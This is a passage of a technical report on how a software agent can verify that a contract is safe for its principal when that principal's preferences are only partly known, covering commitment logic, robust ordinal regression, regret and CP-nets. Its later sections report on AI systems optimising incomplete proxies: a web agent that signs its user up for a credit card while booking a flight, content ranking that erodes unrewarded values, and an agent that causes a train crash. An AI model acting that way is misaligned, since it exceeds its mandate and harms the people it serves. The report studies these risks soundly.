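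Repairing this by writing "if the party chooses this action, then its endings are good" creates the opposite problem when no action is clearly best. Every "if" is then false, so the contract passes without its endings being checked. Desai and colleagues report that this happens in their one-commitment purchase, where the seller has no clear choice at the start because making the offer could leave it at 3 or −2, while staying silent leaves it at 0.

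A sounder rule, which is not in the 2008 paper, would treat an action as possible unless the party has a clearly better one, and then check every ending that remains possible.

*better* has a similar error. According to the text, it should compare an action's endings with those of the alternative, but the printed loop covers every ending the parties can still reach, including the same action's other endings. An action with two possible endings could then be best only if each ending were better than the other. Anyone using the method should program it from the text's explanation and test it first on small contracts with known answers.

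### What the three propositions establish

Desai and colleagues prove three results about their routines. The first, soundness, is that if *choice* returns a satisfiable formula for some first action, and the values are consistent with the 14 constraints, then a Nash equilibrium exists in which no party chooses at random. This holds because the first party has no better action and the parties that act later have also made their best choices, so nobody would change course. We can infer little from this about whether the principal gains, because the purchase without commitments also has an equilibrium, in which nobody trades.

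The second result, incompleteness, is that such an equilibrium can exist even when *choice* finds nothing. In the counterexample, two parties have no commitments to each other, and each would benefit from the other's action. Each ranks the outcomes as the seller does in the purchase without commitments, where holding back gives 5 or 0 and acting gives 1 or −4. Holding back is better whatever the other party does. But *choice* requires every outcome of the chosen action to beat every outcome of the alternative, and 0 does not beat 1. A failure to find a choice therefore doesn't show that the contract is bad.

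The third result is that the formula for safety is satisfiable for every contract, provided the values are consistent with the constraints. A party with no safe action can stay in the starting state, which is no worse than itself. This also covers a party to whom others have made promises, since it can let their offers expire. For promises the party makes itself, the proof relies on the assumption that debtors create only commitments that benefit them.

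The proposition therefore shows that a party always has a safe option, which may be to do nothing, but not that taking part is safe. In the purchase with one commitment, a seller who delivers first ends at −2, and Desai and colleagues call that contract harmful to the seller. The contract still satisfies the proposition, because the seller could have kept its goods. A party also loses the option to do nothing once it has acted. After the company has paid its new supplier $500, it can no longer return to the starting state by waiting, and its safety depends on whether the supplier prefers delivering to breaking its promise.

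The second part of the proof doesn't help an agent that doesn't know its principal's values. A company that knows a day's delay costs it $60 will not promise $500 for delivery in 3 days, but an agent that knows only that the cost is between $10 and $60 might.

Desai and colleagues accept that a designer can also use the safety check to find out whether the parties can make progress safely, and how the answer changes with the open comparisons. A few months later, Narendra's *Generating Correct Protocols from Contracts* (2008) described an algorithm that, instead of checking a contract, generates ways of carrying it out that are safe or beneficial for a party, with some human help.

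### When goods are worth little apart

The assumption that values add up fails for many ordinary purchases. In the Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, programs acted as travel agents for simulated clients. *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) explains that flights and matching hotel rooms were useless to a client without each other. Each program had to buy them in separate markets and could not resell them. Under the scoring rule in *ATTac-2000* (2011), a client without a complete package of flights and rooms scored zero. A complete package scored 1,000, minus a penalty for inconvenient dates and plus any bonuses.

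Suppose a client's flights cost 300, the rooms cost 200, and the dates suit the client perfectly. The full trip is worth 1,000 to the client, so buying it gains 500. Either part alone is worth nothing, so buying only the flights loses 300 and buying only the rooms loses 200. If the trip's value has to be the sum of separate values for the flights and the rooms, those values must total 1,000, for example 500 each. Buying only the flights would then appear to gain 200, and a program that checked the airline's contract would classify it as beneficial even if the hotel had no rooms left.

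Choosing other numbers doesn't solve the problem. If the flights and the rooms are each valued at nothing alone, additivity makes the whole trip worth nothing, and the program turns down a gain of 500. To get the total right, the program has to assign at least one of them a value of 500 or more that it doesn't have by itself.

The opposite error occurs with goods that substitute for each other. Greenwald and colleagues give the example of tickets to a baseball game and a concert held at the same time. If each ticket is worth 100 and costs 60, a program that adds their values calculates a gain of 80 from buying both, but the client can use only one and loses 20.

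Yolum and Singh left such valuations to later work, and Desai and colleagues explicitly exclude them. The routines don't need additivity, since they only compare whole states, so a designer could enter the value of "flights and rooms" directly. The principal would then have to answer many more questions, because ten separate items can form 1,024 bundles. The competition's organisers supplied the scoring rule, but *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) calls it unrealistic to assume that an agent, or its clients, would have complete access to the clients' utility functions. A simpler remedy is to change the contract so that the traveller promises to pay the airline only once the hotel has confirmed the rooms. The traveller then cannot end up paying for flights that it can't use.

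### Checking goals instead of values

Another test uses no numbers. In *Analyzing Contract Robustness through a Model of Commitments*, Chopra, Oren, Desai, Singh and colleagues (2010) call a contract robust for a party if the other side's commitments, once fulfilled, achieve all of the party's goals. Commitments that compensate for a failure also count.

The test requires more detail than the four-part commitment provides. An enhanced commitment divides the antecedent into the promise's trigger and the circumstances it assumes, and divides the consequent into the product, its quality and the process by which the debtor makes it. It also refers to related commitments that apply if circumstances change, if the debtor fails, or if someone needs to verify how the debtor did the work.

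Four basic rules catch simple faults. The contract must say when it begins and ends, the debtor and creditor of every commitment must be contracting parties, they must be different parties, and the terms must be defined. Seven robustness rules are then used to find gaps. Chopra and colleagues developed them using a contract under which the chip assembler ASE would assemble and test semiconductors for Motorola at a plant in Korea. One clause requires ASE to ship the products and, if Motorola rejects any, to develop and carry out a plan to correct the fault.

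| What the rules look for | ASE's promise to ship | ASE's promise to correct faults |
|---|---|---|
| A result that meets a party's goal | The products reach Motorola's site | ASE develops and carries out a plan |
| A standard of quality | No damage | None |
| Requirements on the process | Tests before shipping | None |
| A way to detect breaches of those requirements | A certificate from ASE and a receipt from Motorola | None |
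| A remedy for violation | The promise to correct faults | None |
| A provision for unusual circumstances | None | None |

The last rule is that no party should have to break one commitment in order to keep another.

The table shows a weakness that someone reading the clause might miss. Motorola has a remedy if the chips are faulty, but no standard for judging the remedy. ASE could satisfy the commitment by carrying out a useless plan. The clause also doesn't cover faults that Motorola finds long after delivery. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because the surrounding law can fill them. Chopra and colleagues use this to answer the objection that every remedy would need a further remedy without end, since at some point the remedy is a lawsuit.

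Chopra and colleagues then tried the rules on a contract they had not used in designing them, in which a university juggling club would perform at a dinner for £160. The contract had no explicit end, so it was unclear whether it covered equipment damaged while people were on their way home. It forbade the jugglers to drink before they had finished but gave the organisers no remedy if they did. It also didn't cover what would happen if the jugglers arrived and found the ceiling too low. Chopra and colleagues applied the rules by hand and left automating them to future work. Two contracts, one of which inspired the rules, are too few to show how many real faults the rules would miss.

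An agent applying the rules to the supplier contract would quickly find that it has no quality standard for the parts, no refund if they don't arrive and no provision for a storm. The agent can find these gaps without knowing what a day's delay costs. But the contract would do as well on the rules at $5,000 as at $500, because it would meet the company's goal of getting parts equally well at either price. The value-based test would reject the higher price at once, but it can't assess the refund until someone adds it to the model.

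The two tests therefore work best together, with the goal-based rules first, because each gap the parties close changes the endings the program has to value. Chopra and colleagues also suggest such a combination. They see determining utilities and probabilities in realistic cases as the main practical obstacle.

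## What does a passed check prove when some preferences are unknown?

A satisfiable formula shows only that the contract is good under at least one utility function compatible with the known preferences. The supplier contract at $500 changes the company's position by 40 − *d* dollars, where *d* is what a day costs the company, known only to be between $10 and $60. A solver can satisfy the formula by setting *d* to $20, but if a day actually costs the company $50, it would lose $10 by signing.

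Desai and colleagues treat a satisfiable formula as a guarantee that the contract will end well for a given party. This is correct if the agent knows whether each comparison in the formula is true, because the check then has no unknown comparisons to fill in. Desai and colleagues leave correctness under partial knowledge of the constraints to future study.

### Some preferences or all of them

To get a guarantee, the agent has to put the opposite question to the solver. Let *K* stand for everything the agent knows about the company's preferences and *S* for the statement that the contract is safe. If *K* and not-*S* cannot both be true, no compatible utility function makes the contract unsafe. The agent needs the answers to two questions:

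| Can *K* and *S* both hold? | Can *K* and not-*S* both hold? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Guaranteed safe | $475, 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Possibly safe, but not guaranteed | $500, 3 days |
| No | Yes | Unsafe for every compatible company | $535, 3 days |
| No | No | *K* contradicts itself | Any contract |

A program that checks only the second question will give a misleading result in the last row. If the agent has recorded both that a day costs at most $60 and that it costs at least $70, no value of *d* is left to make a contract unsafe, so every contract passes. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, list several reasons why no utility function may fit a person's statements. The person may have made a mistake, have unstable preferences, be thinking of a criterion that the model leaves out, or have preferences that the assumed type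 of function cannot express. They also give a program that finds the smallest set of statements whose removal restores consistency.

### Is it cautious to assume that open comparisons are false?

The 2008 paper lets the solver assume that an open comparison is false. This is cautious in a formula built only from "and" and "or", because changing a comparison from false to true can never turn such a formula from true to false. A contract that passes with every open comparison set to false would therefore still pass if any of them were true. For the contract at $500, the open comparison is whether the company values the contract at least as much as its present supplier. The solver sets it to false, and the contract fails.

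However, the 2008 formulas also contain "not", because a bad state passes the check if the party that could still act would *not* stop there. This is how the assumption can hide a loss, as in the purchase with one commitment. The following example, which is original to this report, shows what the solver then assumes about the other party.

Suppose a company pays $500 for a machine that needs an activation code. The seller has promised the machine but not the code. Once the company has paid and received the machine, both parties have met their commitments, and the seller can either send the code or keep it. Compared with the start, the company is $100 better off if it gets the code and $500 worse off if it doesn't. The company's agent doesn't know whether the seller prefers to send the code or keep it.

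| | "The seller prefers keeping the code" | "The seller prefers sending it" | Check of the ending without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful seller | True | False | Fails |
| Helpful seller | False | True | Passes |
| What the solver assumes | False | False | Passes |

The check accepts an ending in which the company may lose $500. Because both comparisons are false, the solver in effect treats the seller as indifferent, and an indifferent seller might well keep the code.

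Assuming the worse answer for each open comparison would fix this, but it can be too strict when several comparisons depend on the same unknown. Suppose a contract lets the company's production manager, who knows the cost *d* of a day's delay, choose between delivery in 3 days for $500 and delivery in 1 day for $570. Compared with the present supplier, the slow option changes the company's position by 40 − *d* dollars and the fast one by *d* − 30. The slow option is safe if *d* is at most $40 and the fast one if *d* is at least $30, so the manager always has a safe choice. A program that sets both comparisons to false rejects the contract, although no single value of *d* makes both false. Checking whether *K* and not-*S* can both hold gives the right answer because it considers the comparisons together.

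### A test over every compatible utility function

Let *U* be the set of compatible utility functions and *b* the baseline. A contract is guaranteed safe if, for every outcome *x* that it allows,

min over *u* in *U* of [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*b*)] ≥ 0.

If the minimum is above zero for every outcome, the contract is guaranteed to be beneficial. A short two-part proof shows that this is the right test.

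A contract that passes leaves the principal no worse off, provided the principal's true utility function *u*\* belongs to *U*. Whatever outcome *x* occurs, *u*\*(*x*) − *u*\*(*b*) is at least the minimum, which is at least zero because the contract passed.

*A failed check means the principal could lose.* If the contract fails, then *u*(*x*) < *u*(*b*) for some outcome *x* and some function *u* in *U*. This *u* is consistent with everything the agent knows, so the agent cannot rule out that its principal has this utility function and would end up worse off if *x* occurred. A more lenient test based on the same knowledge therefore could not keep the guarantee.

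The guarantee therefore depends on how well the set *U* and the list of outcomes were chosen. If the principal cares about something that the utility functions in *U* leave out, its true utility function is not in *U*, and the first part of the proof does not apply.

If chance decides between two results with known probabilities, the agent can treat the pair as one outcome and use its expected utility. If another party decides, the agent has to test each result separately. A contract is possibly safe only if all of its outcomes are safe under the same utility function. Suppose the supplier may choose between delivering in 3 days for $500 and delivering in 1 day for $590. The first result is safe for companies that lose at most $40 per day of waiting, and the second for those that lose at least $50. Each result is therefore possibly safe, but no company is safe under both, and a company that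 loses $45 per day is $5 worse off either way.

Greco and colleagues published the same kind of test for ranking options. They call option *a* necessarily preferred to *b* if every compatible function values *a* at least as highly as *b*, and possibly preferred if at least one does. The proof above justifies extending the test to the outcomes of a contract and a baseline. If the agent knows only which direction is better on each criterion, the necessary ranking reduces to dominance, so a contract passes only if it is at least as good as the baseline on every criterion. Each new preference statement that dominance doesn't already imply adds to the necessary ranking and removes something from the possible one.

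### Weighing several unknowns together

The test becomes easy to compute if utility is a weighted sum of attributes and the agent's knowledge consists of linear inequalities. Write the weights as a vector *w*, the knowledge as *Aw* ≥ *c*, and the difference between an outcome's attributes and the baseline's as *g*. For each outcome, the program has to

minimise *w* · *g* subject to *Aw* ≥ *c*.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

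Suppose each defective part costs the company an unknown amount *f*. A supplier offers a batch for $500 in 4 days, with three fewer defective parts than the present supplier's batches. Signing would change the company's position by 40 − 2*d* + 3*f*. The agent knows that *d*, the cost of a day's delay, is between $10 and $60. It also knows that the company once accepted an extra day's delay to get two fewer defective parts at the same price, so 2*f* is at least as large as *d*.

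If the agent takes the worst value of each unknown separately, it combines the highest *d*, $60, with the lowest possible *f*, $5, and finds a loss of $65. But a company with those values would never have made the earlier choice. The linear program excludes this combination and finds the true worst case at *d* = $60 and *f* = $30, where the company gains $10. The contract is therefore guaranteed to benefit the company, even though the agent knows neither cost exactly.

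Anyone can confirm the result without trusting the solver, because

40 − 2*d* + 3*f* = 1.5 × (2*f* − *d*) + 0.5 × (60 − *d*) + 10.

The agent knows that neither bracket is negative, so the total is at least $10. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 are a certificate of safety. In general, a certificate is a list *y* of nonnegative multipliers with *A*ᵀ*y* = *g* and *c* · *y* ≥ 0. It proves safety because *w* · *g* = (*Aw*) · *y* ≥ *c* · *y* ≥ 0. By Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, a certificate exists whenever the agent's knowledge is consistent and the contract passes. If none exists, the linear program finds weights for which the company loses. For example, at $500 and 3 days with no change in quality, it finds *d* = $60 and a loss of $20. The principal can check a certificate or a set of losing weights by hand.

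The guarantee also depends on the assumed form of the utility function. The calculation above assumed that the fourth day of waiting costs as much as the third. Greco and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the value each criterion contributes never falls as the criterion improves. The problem is still a linear program, because it involves those values only at the points that occur in the comparisons. Suppose the agent knows only that the third and fourth days each cost between $10 and $60, and that the company's earlier choice concerned a third day. The third day might cost $10, the fourth $60 and a defective part $5. The company would then lose $15, so the contract no longer passes.

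When goods are worth more together, as flights and hotel rooms can be, the utility function must include terms for combinations. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) shows that the test remains a linear program if the agent knows which groups of items interact. If the agent doesn't know, a direct test over all the simplest models that fit the person's statements takes far more computation.

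### Signing without a guarantee

At $500 and 3 days, the contract is possibly safe but not guaranteed safe. Two common decision rules would still have the agent sign.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision, for a given utility function, as the best available utility minus the utility of that decision. The minimax regret rule picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

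| Decision | Regret if a day costs $10 | Regret if a day costs $60 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Decline | $30 | $0 | $30 |

The other rule is to maximise expected value. If the agent treats every cost from $10 to $60 as equally likely, the average cost is $35 and the expected gain from signing is $5. Signing has a 60% chance of a gain, averaging $15, and a 40% chance of a loss, averaging $10.

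In this example, both rules reduce to checking whether the midpoint of the range, $35, is below $40, so their agreement adds little reassurance. Spreading the probabilities evenly over the cost of a day is also a choice. If the agent instead assumed that the time the company would wait to save a dollar is evenly spread, the average cost of a day would be about $21.50 and the expected gain about $18.50.

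Choosing by minimax regret guarantees that the company will end no more than $20 below the better of its two options. This limits the size of a mistake, but it guarantees safety only when the bound is zero. *RIGA* (2023), which describes a method for finding good solutions while questioning the user, states that if minimax regret is zero, the option it selects is certain to be optimal. In a choice between signing and declining, the largest regret of signing is zero exactly when the contract is guaranteed safe. A principal who can tolerate a small loss could therefore set a limit above zero and have the agent sign whenever the largest regret of signing stays within it.

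*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) warns that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. For example, if a third supplier offers the same parts for $510 in 2 days, the largest regret of signing at $500 rises from $20 to $50. The paper also warns that a small bound doesn't mean the program has learned the person's utility function.

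A positive expected value means a gain on average over many similar contracts, if the probabilities are right. A company that signs only one such contract loses $20 if its days cost $60.

The maxmin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case, protects the company from a very bad final position but not from a loss relative to the baseline. If utility is minus the price minus the cost of waiting, the worst case is −$680 under the contract at $500 and −$660 with the present supplier, so a company using maxmin would decline the contract. But it would accept delivery in 1 day for $570, because the worst case there is only −$630. If each day of waiting actually costs the company $10, it would then pay $30 more to save a day and end up $20 worse off than with its present supplier.

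### Leaving the status quo only for a sure improvement

The economist Truman Bewley based a theory of choice on this kind of guarantee. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which first circulated in 1986, is about people who know what they want but don't know the probabilities. Such a person has a set of probability distributions and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

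In the earlier example, each day costs the company $20, and the supplier sometimes delivers in 6 days instead of 3. A late delivery turns a gain of $20 into a loss of $40. If the probability of a late delivery is *q*, the expected change from signing, in dollars, is 20 − 60*q*. If the agent knows that *q* is between 5% and 30%, the change lies between +$2 and +$17, and the rule is to sign. If *q* could be as high as 40%, the change could be −$4, and the rule is to decline. The calculation is the same as with an unknown delay cost. Because Bewley requires a strict improvement, his rule corresponds to signing only contracts that are guaranteed beneficial.

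Bewley is clear that rationality doesn't require inertia. If the person prefers neither option, choosing either one is consistent with pursuing their interests. A better reason for inertia appears when offers arrive one after another. Suppose an agent signs any contract that is possibly safe compared with the current position:

1. It moves from $540 and 2 days to $500 and 3 days, which is safe if a day costs at most $40.
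2. It then moves to $550 and 2 days, which is safe if a day costs at least $50.

The company now gets the same delivery as at the start and pays $10 more, which is worse at every possible delay cost. Economists call such a sequence a money pump, because a counterparty can repeat it. An agent cannot be exploited this way if it accepts only changes guaranteed to leave the company no worse off, since every compatible utility function then rates each new position at least as highly as the one before. Greco and colleagues prove that necessary preference is transitive, while possible preference need not be.

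Relaxing the rule slightly can bring the problem back. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies people with several "selves". Each self approves a choice only if all of its own beliefs support it, but the person acts if any one self approves. A company could work this way if its finance department valued a day at $10 to $25 and its warehouse valued it at $45 to $60. Finance would be sure that the contract at $500 was good. The warehouse would then be sure that it was worth paying $44 to get the day back, and the company would end up with its original delivery time at a price of $544.

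### When the agent knows only an order

People often find it easier to rank options than to put prices on them. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores statements of the form "if this holds, I prefer that, all else being equal". A company might tell its agent that:

- it prefers fast delivery to slow delivery;
- it prefers paying on delivery to paying in advance;
- if it pays in advance, it prefers to be insured;
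- if it pays on delivery, it prefers to avoid the insurance.

Suppose the company now gets slow delivery, pays in advance and has insurance. A new contract offers fast delivery, payment on delivery and no insurance. The agent can reach the new terms by changing the delivery, then the payment, then the insurance, and the company's statements support each change. A supported change to one feature is called an improving flip, and one outcome dominates another if a sequence of improving flips leads from the second to the first. The new contract dominates the old terms, so every ranking that agrees with the statements puts it higher, and the contract is guaranteed beneficial. The order of the flips matters, because dropping the insurance while the company still pays in advance would make things worse.

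Finding a suitable order can be very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved that testing dominance is PSPACE-complete in general. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but no known method solves the hardest of them quickly. The proof takes planning problems, in which a program must find a series of actions that reaches a goal, and turns the actions into flips. The test is easier for some networks whose dependencies form no loop, as in the company's statements, where insurance depends on payment but payment depends on nothing.

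Loops occur in ordinary preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat, meat with red wine, white wine with fish, and fish with white wine. These preferences are consistent, but only a network with a loop can express them. Other loops imply that an outcome is better than itself, and detecting this contradiction is as hard as testing dominance. For a contract with ten yes-or-no terms, a program can search all 1,024 combinations. With 50 terms there are more than a quadrillion, and if an agent runs out of time during the search, it has proved nothing about the contract.

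Rankings of single features also don't show how much of one feature the principal would give up for another. If the agent knows only that cheaper is better and faster is better, a contract with 3-day delivery never dominates the present supplier's 2-day offer, even at a price of $1. If the agent also knows that a day's delay costs the principal between $10 and $60, it can guarantee that the contract is safe at any price up to $480.

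An agent can use such limited knowledge to narrow down the offers and leave the final choice to the principal. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) gives the example of Bob, who wants piano lessons. From one teacher he prefers private lessons at $35 to a class of five at $15, and from another he prefers a class of three at $20 to private lessons at $40. He can't choose between these two favourites until he has attended the trial lessons. He isn't indifferent, because he would not be content to toss a coin. An agent that knows these preferences can discard the other two offers and give Bob a shortlist of his two favourites.

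Bonatti and colleagues also propose axioms for uncertain outcomes. From these they prove that if every possible result of one option is at least as good as every possible result of another, the first option is at least as good whatever the probabilities. An agent could use this to pass a contract without any numbers. Their sixth axiom, however, conflicts with the test over all compatible utility functions. It implies that a lottery can be better than the baseline only if at least one of its prizes is. For example, a contract might offer an even chance of getting the parts for $500 in 3 days or for $570 in 1 day. Neither result is certain to be better than the present supplier. But the average price is $535 and the average wait is 2 days, so in expectation the lottery beats the present supplier by $5 at every possible delay cost. If the company has a definite delay cost that the agent doesn't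 know, following the axiom would mean rejecting a lottery that is certain to raise the company's expected utility.

*Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) derives another kind of guarantee from rankings. Two parties take turns proposing outcomes from a fixed list, without repeating any, and if they reject all the others, the last one left becomes the agreement. With five possible contracts, each party can reject two proposals and so avoid the two contracts it likes least, even if it knows nothing about the other party's ranking. But the protocol assumes that both parties prefer any agreement to none. If only two of the five contracts are better for the company than its present supplier, it could still end up with its third choice and be worse off. To be safe, an agent would have to include the baseline in its ranking and be free to walk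 away.

### What caution costs

An agent that requires a guarantee will refuse many good contracts. With delivery in 3 days, it accepts prices only up to $480. If a day actually costs the company $20, any price below $520 would benefit the company, but the agent turns down every offer between $480 and $520.

The loss grows if both sides are cautious. Suppose the new supplier's agent knows only that filling the order will cost its principal between $430 and $490. It will not sign below $490, and the company's agent will not sign above $480, so no price passes both checks. If the true figures lie in the middle of their ranges, the supplier's cost is $460 and the company would gain at any price below $505, so they forgo a joint gain of $45. Bewley shows that two people with the same preferences may likewise fail to insure each other even when they face very different risks. He suggests that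 this could explain why many insurance markets don't exist, but says only careful empirical work could confirm it.

Checking contracts one at a time can also reject contracts that would pass together. Suppose the company could pay $30 more to receive another shipment a day sooner, and a day's delay costs the same for both shipments. The slower parts contract changes the company's position by 40 − *d* and the faster shipment changes it by *d* − 30. Neither passes alone, but together they gain $10 whatever a day costs. Bewley gives a similar example of someone who borrows against an uncertain income and may later be offered insurance. Buying the insurance when it is offered is not a sure improvement. But if the person had planned from the start to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if it was offered, the plan would have been better under every probability they considered possible.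 An agent should therefore test related contracts as a package where it can.

The strict test can reject a contract that is worthwhile on average because of a small possible loss. At a price of $481, the company can lose at most $1, and only if a day costs more than $59. If all costs from $10 to $60 are equally likely, signing gains $24 on average, but the test still rejects the contract. If the company is willing to take that risk, it can set a maximum loss of, say, $5, and its agent can then guarantee that it will end up no more than $5 worse off.

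## What if the contract affects something the agent does not know the principal values?

A test over every compatible utility function protects the principal only if the principal's true utility function is among them. Suppose the new supplier offers the parts for $475 in 3 days, which was safe at every delay cost from $10 to $60, but adds a clause that lets it resell the company's order data. The agent's model includes only price and delivery time, so the calculation leaves out the clause. The agent still calculates a gain of 65 − *d* dollars, and the contract passes.

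If the company cares who sees its orders, then who sees them is an omitted attribute, meaning a feature of outcomes that the principal cares about but the agent's model leaves out. An agent can also cause such effects even when no contract clause requires it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes a web agent that, while booking a flight, also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal.

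### Two companies that give the same answers

Suppose two companies each lose $20 from a day's delay. Company A makes garden chairs from a public catalogue and doesn't care who knows what it orders. Company B orders parts months before it launches a product, and it would lose $200 if its rivals bought its order data.

| | Price and delivery | Resale of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | +$45 | $0 | +$45 |
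| Company B | +$45 | −$200 | −$155 |

Companies A and B would answer every question about prices and delivery times the same way, so a test that uses only those answers must give the same result for both. If the test passes the contract, B loses $155, and if it rejects the contract, A misses a gain of $45. Asking for the exact cost of a day's delay doesn't help, since both companies would reply "$20".

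A test that uses only the recorded attributes can be safe for every possible company only if it rejects every contract. The model describes this contract the same way with or without the clause, so a test that rejects one version must reject the other. Even at a price of $1, which would gain each company $519 on price and delivery, a third company might lose $600 from the resale. This argument is a derivation rather than a published result, but it needs only the fact that a test gives the same output for the same input.

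The agent can resolve this if it has some information about what the model leaves out. For example, if it knew that resale could cost the company at most $5, the contract at $475 would pass, because the worst case would be 65 − 60 − 5 = $0.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine's objective leaves out attributes that a human cares about. In the model, the human cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

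If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise a recorded attribute, and score higher.

That outcome may or may not be bad for the human. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is as bad as one likes. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any continuous, increasing proxy on fewer than *L* attributes eventually brings the human down to that level or below, if two conditions hold:

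- For every utility level, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary for the guarantee of harm. It holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less and less valuable relative to the resources it uses and some technical requirements are met.

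Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks content. The designers care about the sum of four attributes but reward only two of them, advertising revenue and engagement. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
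|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting point. The floor at zero keeps the loss small here, which is why the theorem needs its second condition. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) accepted the result as interesting but recorded doubts about how far it applies to real settings.

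An agent can also cause harm by misjudging the value of something it does model. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees with the humans about the other three settings but gives the crash the highest value will cause the crash if it optimises. They also find conditions under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic. These results show that such proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Still, adding resale to the agent's model would not be enough, because the agent would also need a range for the cost of resale that includes the true figure.

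### What carries over to a single contract

The theorem concerns a robot that optimises without limit, so it doesn't imply that the supplier contract is harmful. The contract makes only one change, which may leave the omitted attributes alone or even improve them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy that would be ruinous if a very capable agent pursued it can still improve outcomes if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. One purchase of parts is probably closer to the limited case.

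The trade-off between recorded and omitted attributes does carry over, because an agent that searches through many offers is also optimising. Suppose the supplier can earn $25 by reselling the data and passes the full amount on as a discount. Its two offers are then $500 without the clause and $475 with it. The strict test rejects the first, since a day's delay might cost $60, and passes the second. Company B would have gained $20 from the first offer but loses $155 from the second. This can happen without the supplier intending any harm. The more offers an agent compares on price and delivery alone, the more it will favour suppliers who fund their discounts through terms it does not compare.

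A good record with past contracts gives little protection against a new kind of clause. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower bound on how much an agent truly gains over a base policy, the behaviour it starts from, when it pursues a proxy and is penalised for departing from that behaviour. But the agent can't use the bound to guarantee an improvement that requires doing something the base policy never did. If none of the company's earlier suppliers resold data, the agent can't infer how the company values resale from its satisfaction with those suppliers.

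Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the human interrupt the robot and change the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case, the robot destroys a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, and the best the human can do is switch it off at once. Similarly, in the case of the two companies, the only test that is safe for everyone rejects every contract.

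They get a better result by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a recorded one. If the proxy also covers the attributes that matter most to the human relative to the resources they use, small enough steps are sure to help. A company could do something similar by signing for one shipment and checking the effects before agreeing to the next. This works if the quality of the parts declines slowly, but it helps much less with data, which the company can't get back after the first sale.

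### How courts and customs fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why contracts between people have always left things out: the parties can't think of every contingency, drafting is expensive, courts can't verify some facts, and sometimes the parties plan to renegotiate or let a third party decide later. They find parallels for most of these reasons in the design of AI objectives, and conclude that misspecification is routine and that better engineering would not remove it.

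Their main example is a worker who carries boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box. There is a vase in the way, which the contract doesn't mention. The worker walks around it because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. The worker acts differently because law and custom add implied terms to her contract.

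Software agents would need a substitute for this, with a source of implied terms, a way for an agent to predict them before it acts, someone to settle disputes, and a penalty that affects the agent or the person behind it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building agents that assign negative value to actions they expect the community to condemn. They think external penalties are difficult to transfer to AI systems, and they leave open whether robots will need their own legal institutions.

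One proposal for such machinery, *Agent TCP/IP* (2025), combines contract terms in executable code with enforcement by ordinary law. The code can specify how a buyer may use data and what royalties the buyer owes. This helps with written terms but not with the vase problem, in which nobody wrote down the relevant term.

Language models may be able to identify some of the values the agent doesn't know about. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, removed a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could treat such predictions as evidence and that parties could regulate their use with "Choice of Model" clauses. Before signing, an agent could similarly ask a model which protections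 a contract of this kind would normally contain.

The models did much worse, at about 60%, when the parties had chosen unusual terms, and Company B's concern about its launch dates might well be unusual. The models also predicted what two parties had agreed, which can differ from what one of them needs. An implied term doesn't help much against the clause in the example either, because the contract expressly allows resale and so leaves no gap for a court to fill.

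### Requiring that nothing else changes

The agent could instead insist that the contract leave everything outside its model as it would otherwise have been. Let *r* stand for the recorded attributes and *h* for the omitted ones, with *c* for the contract and *b* for the baseline as before. If the contract leaves *h* at its baseline level, the company's true gain is

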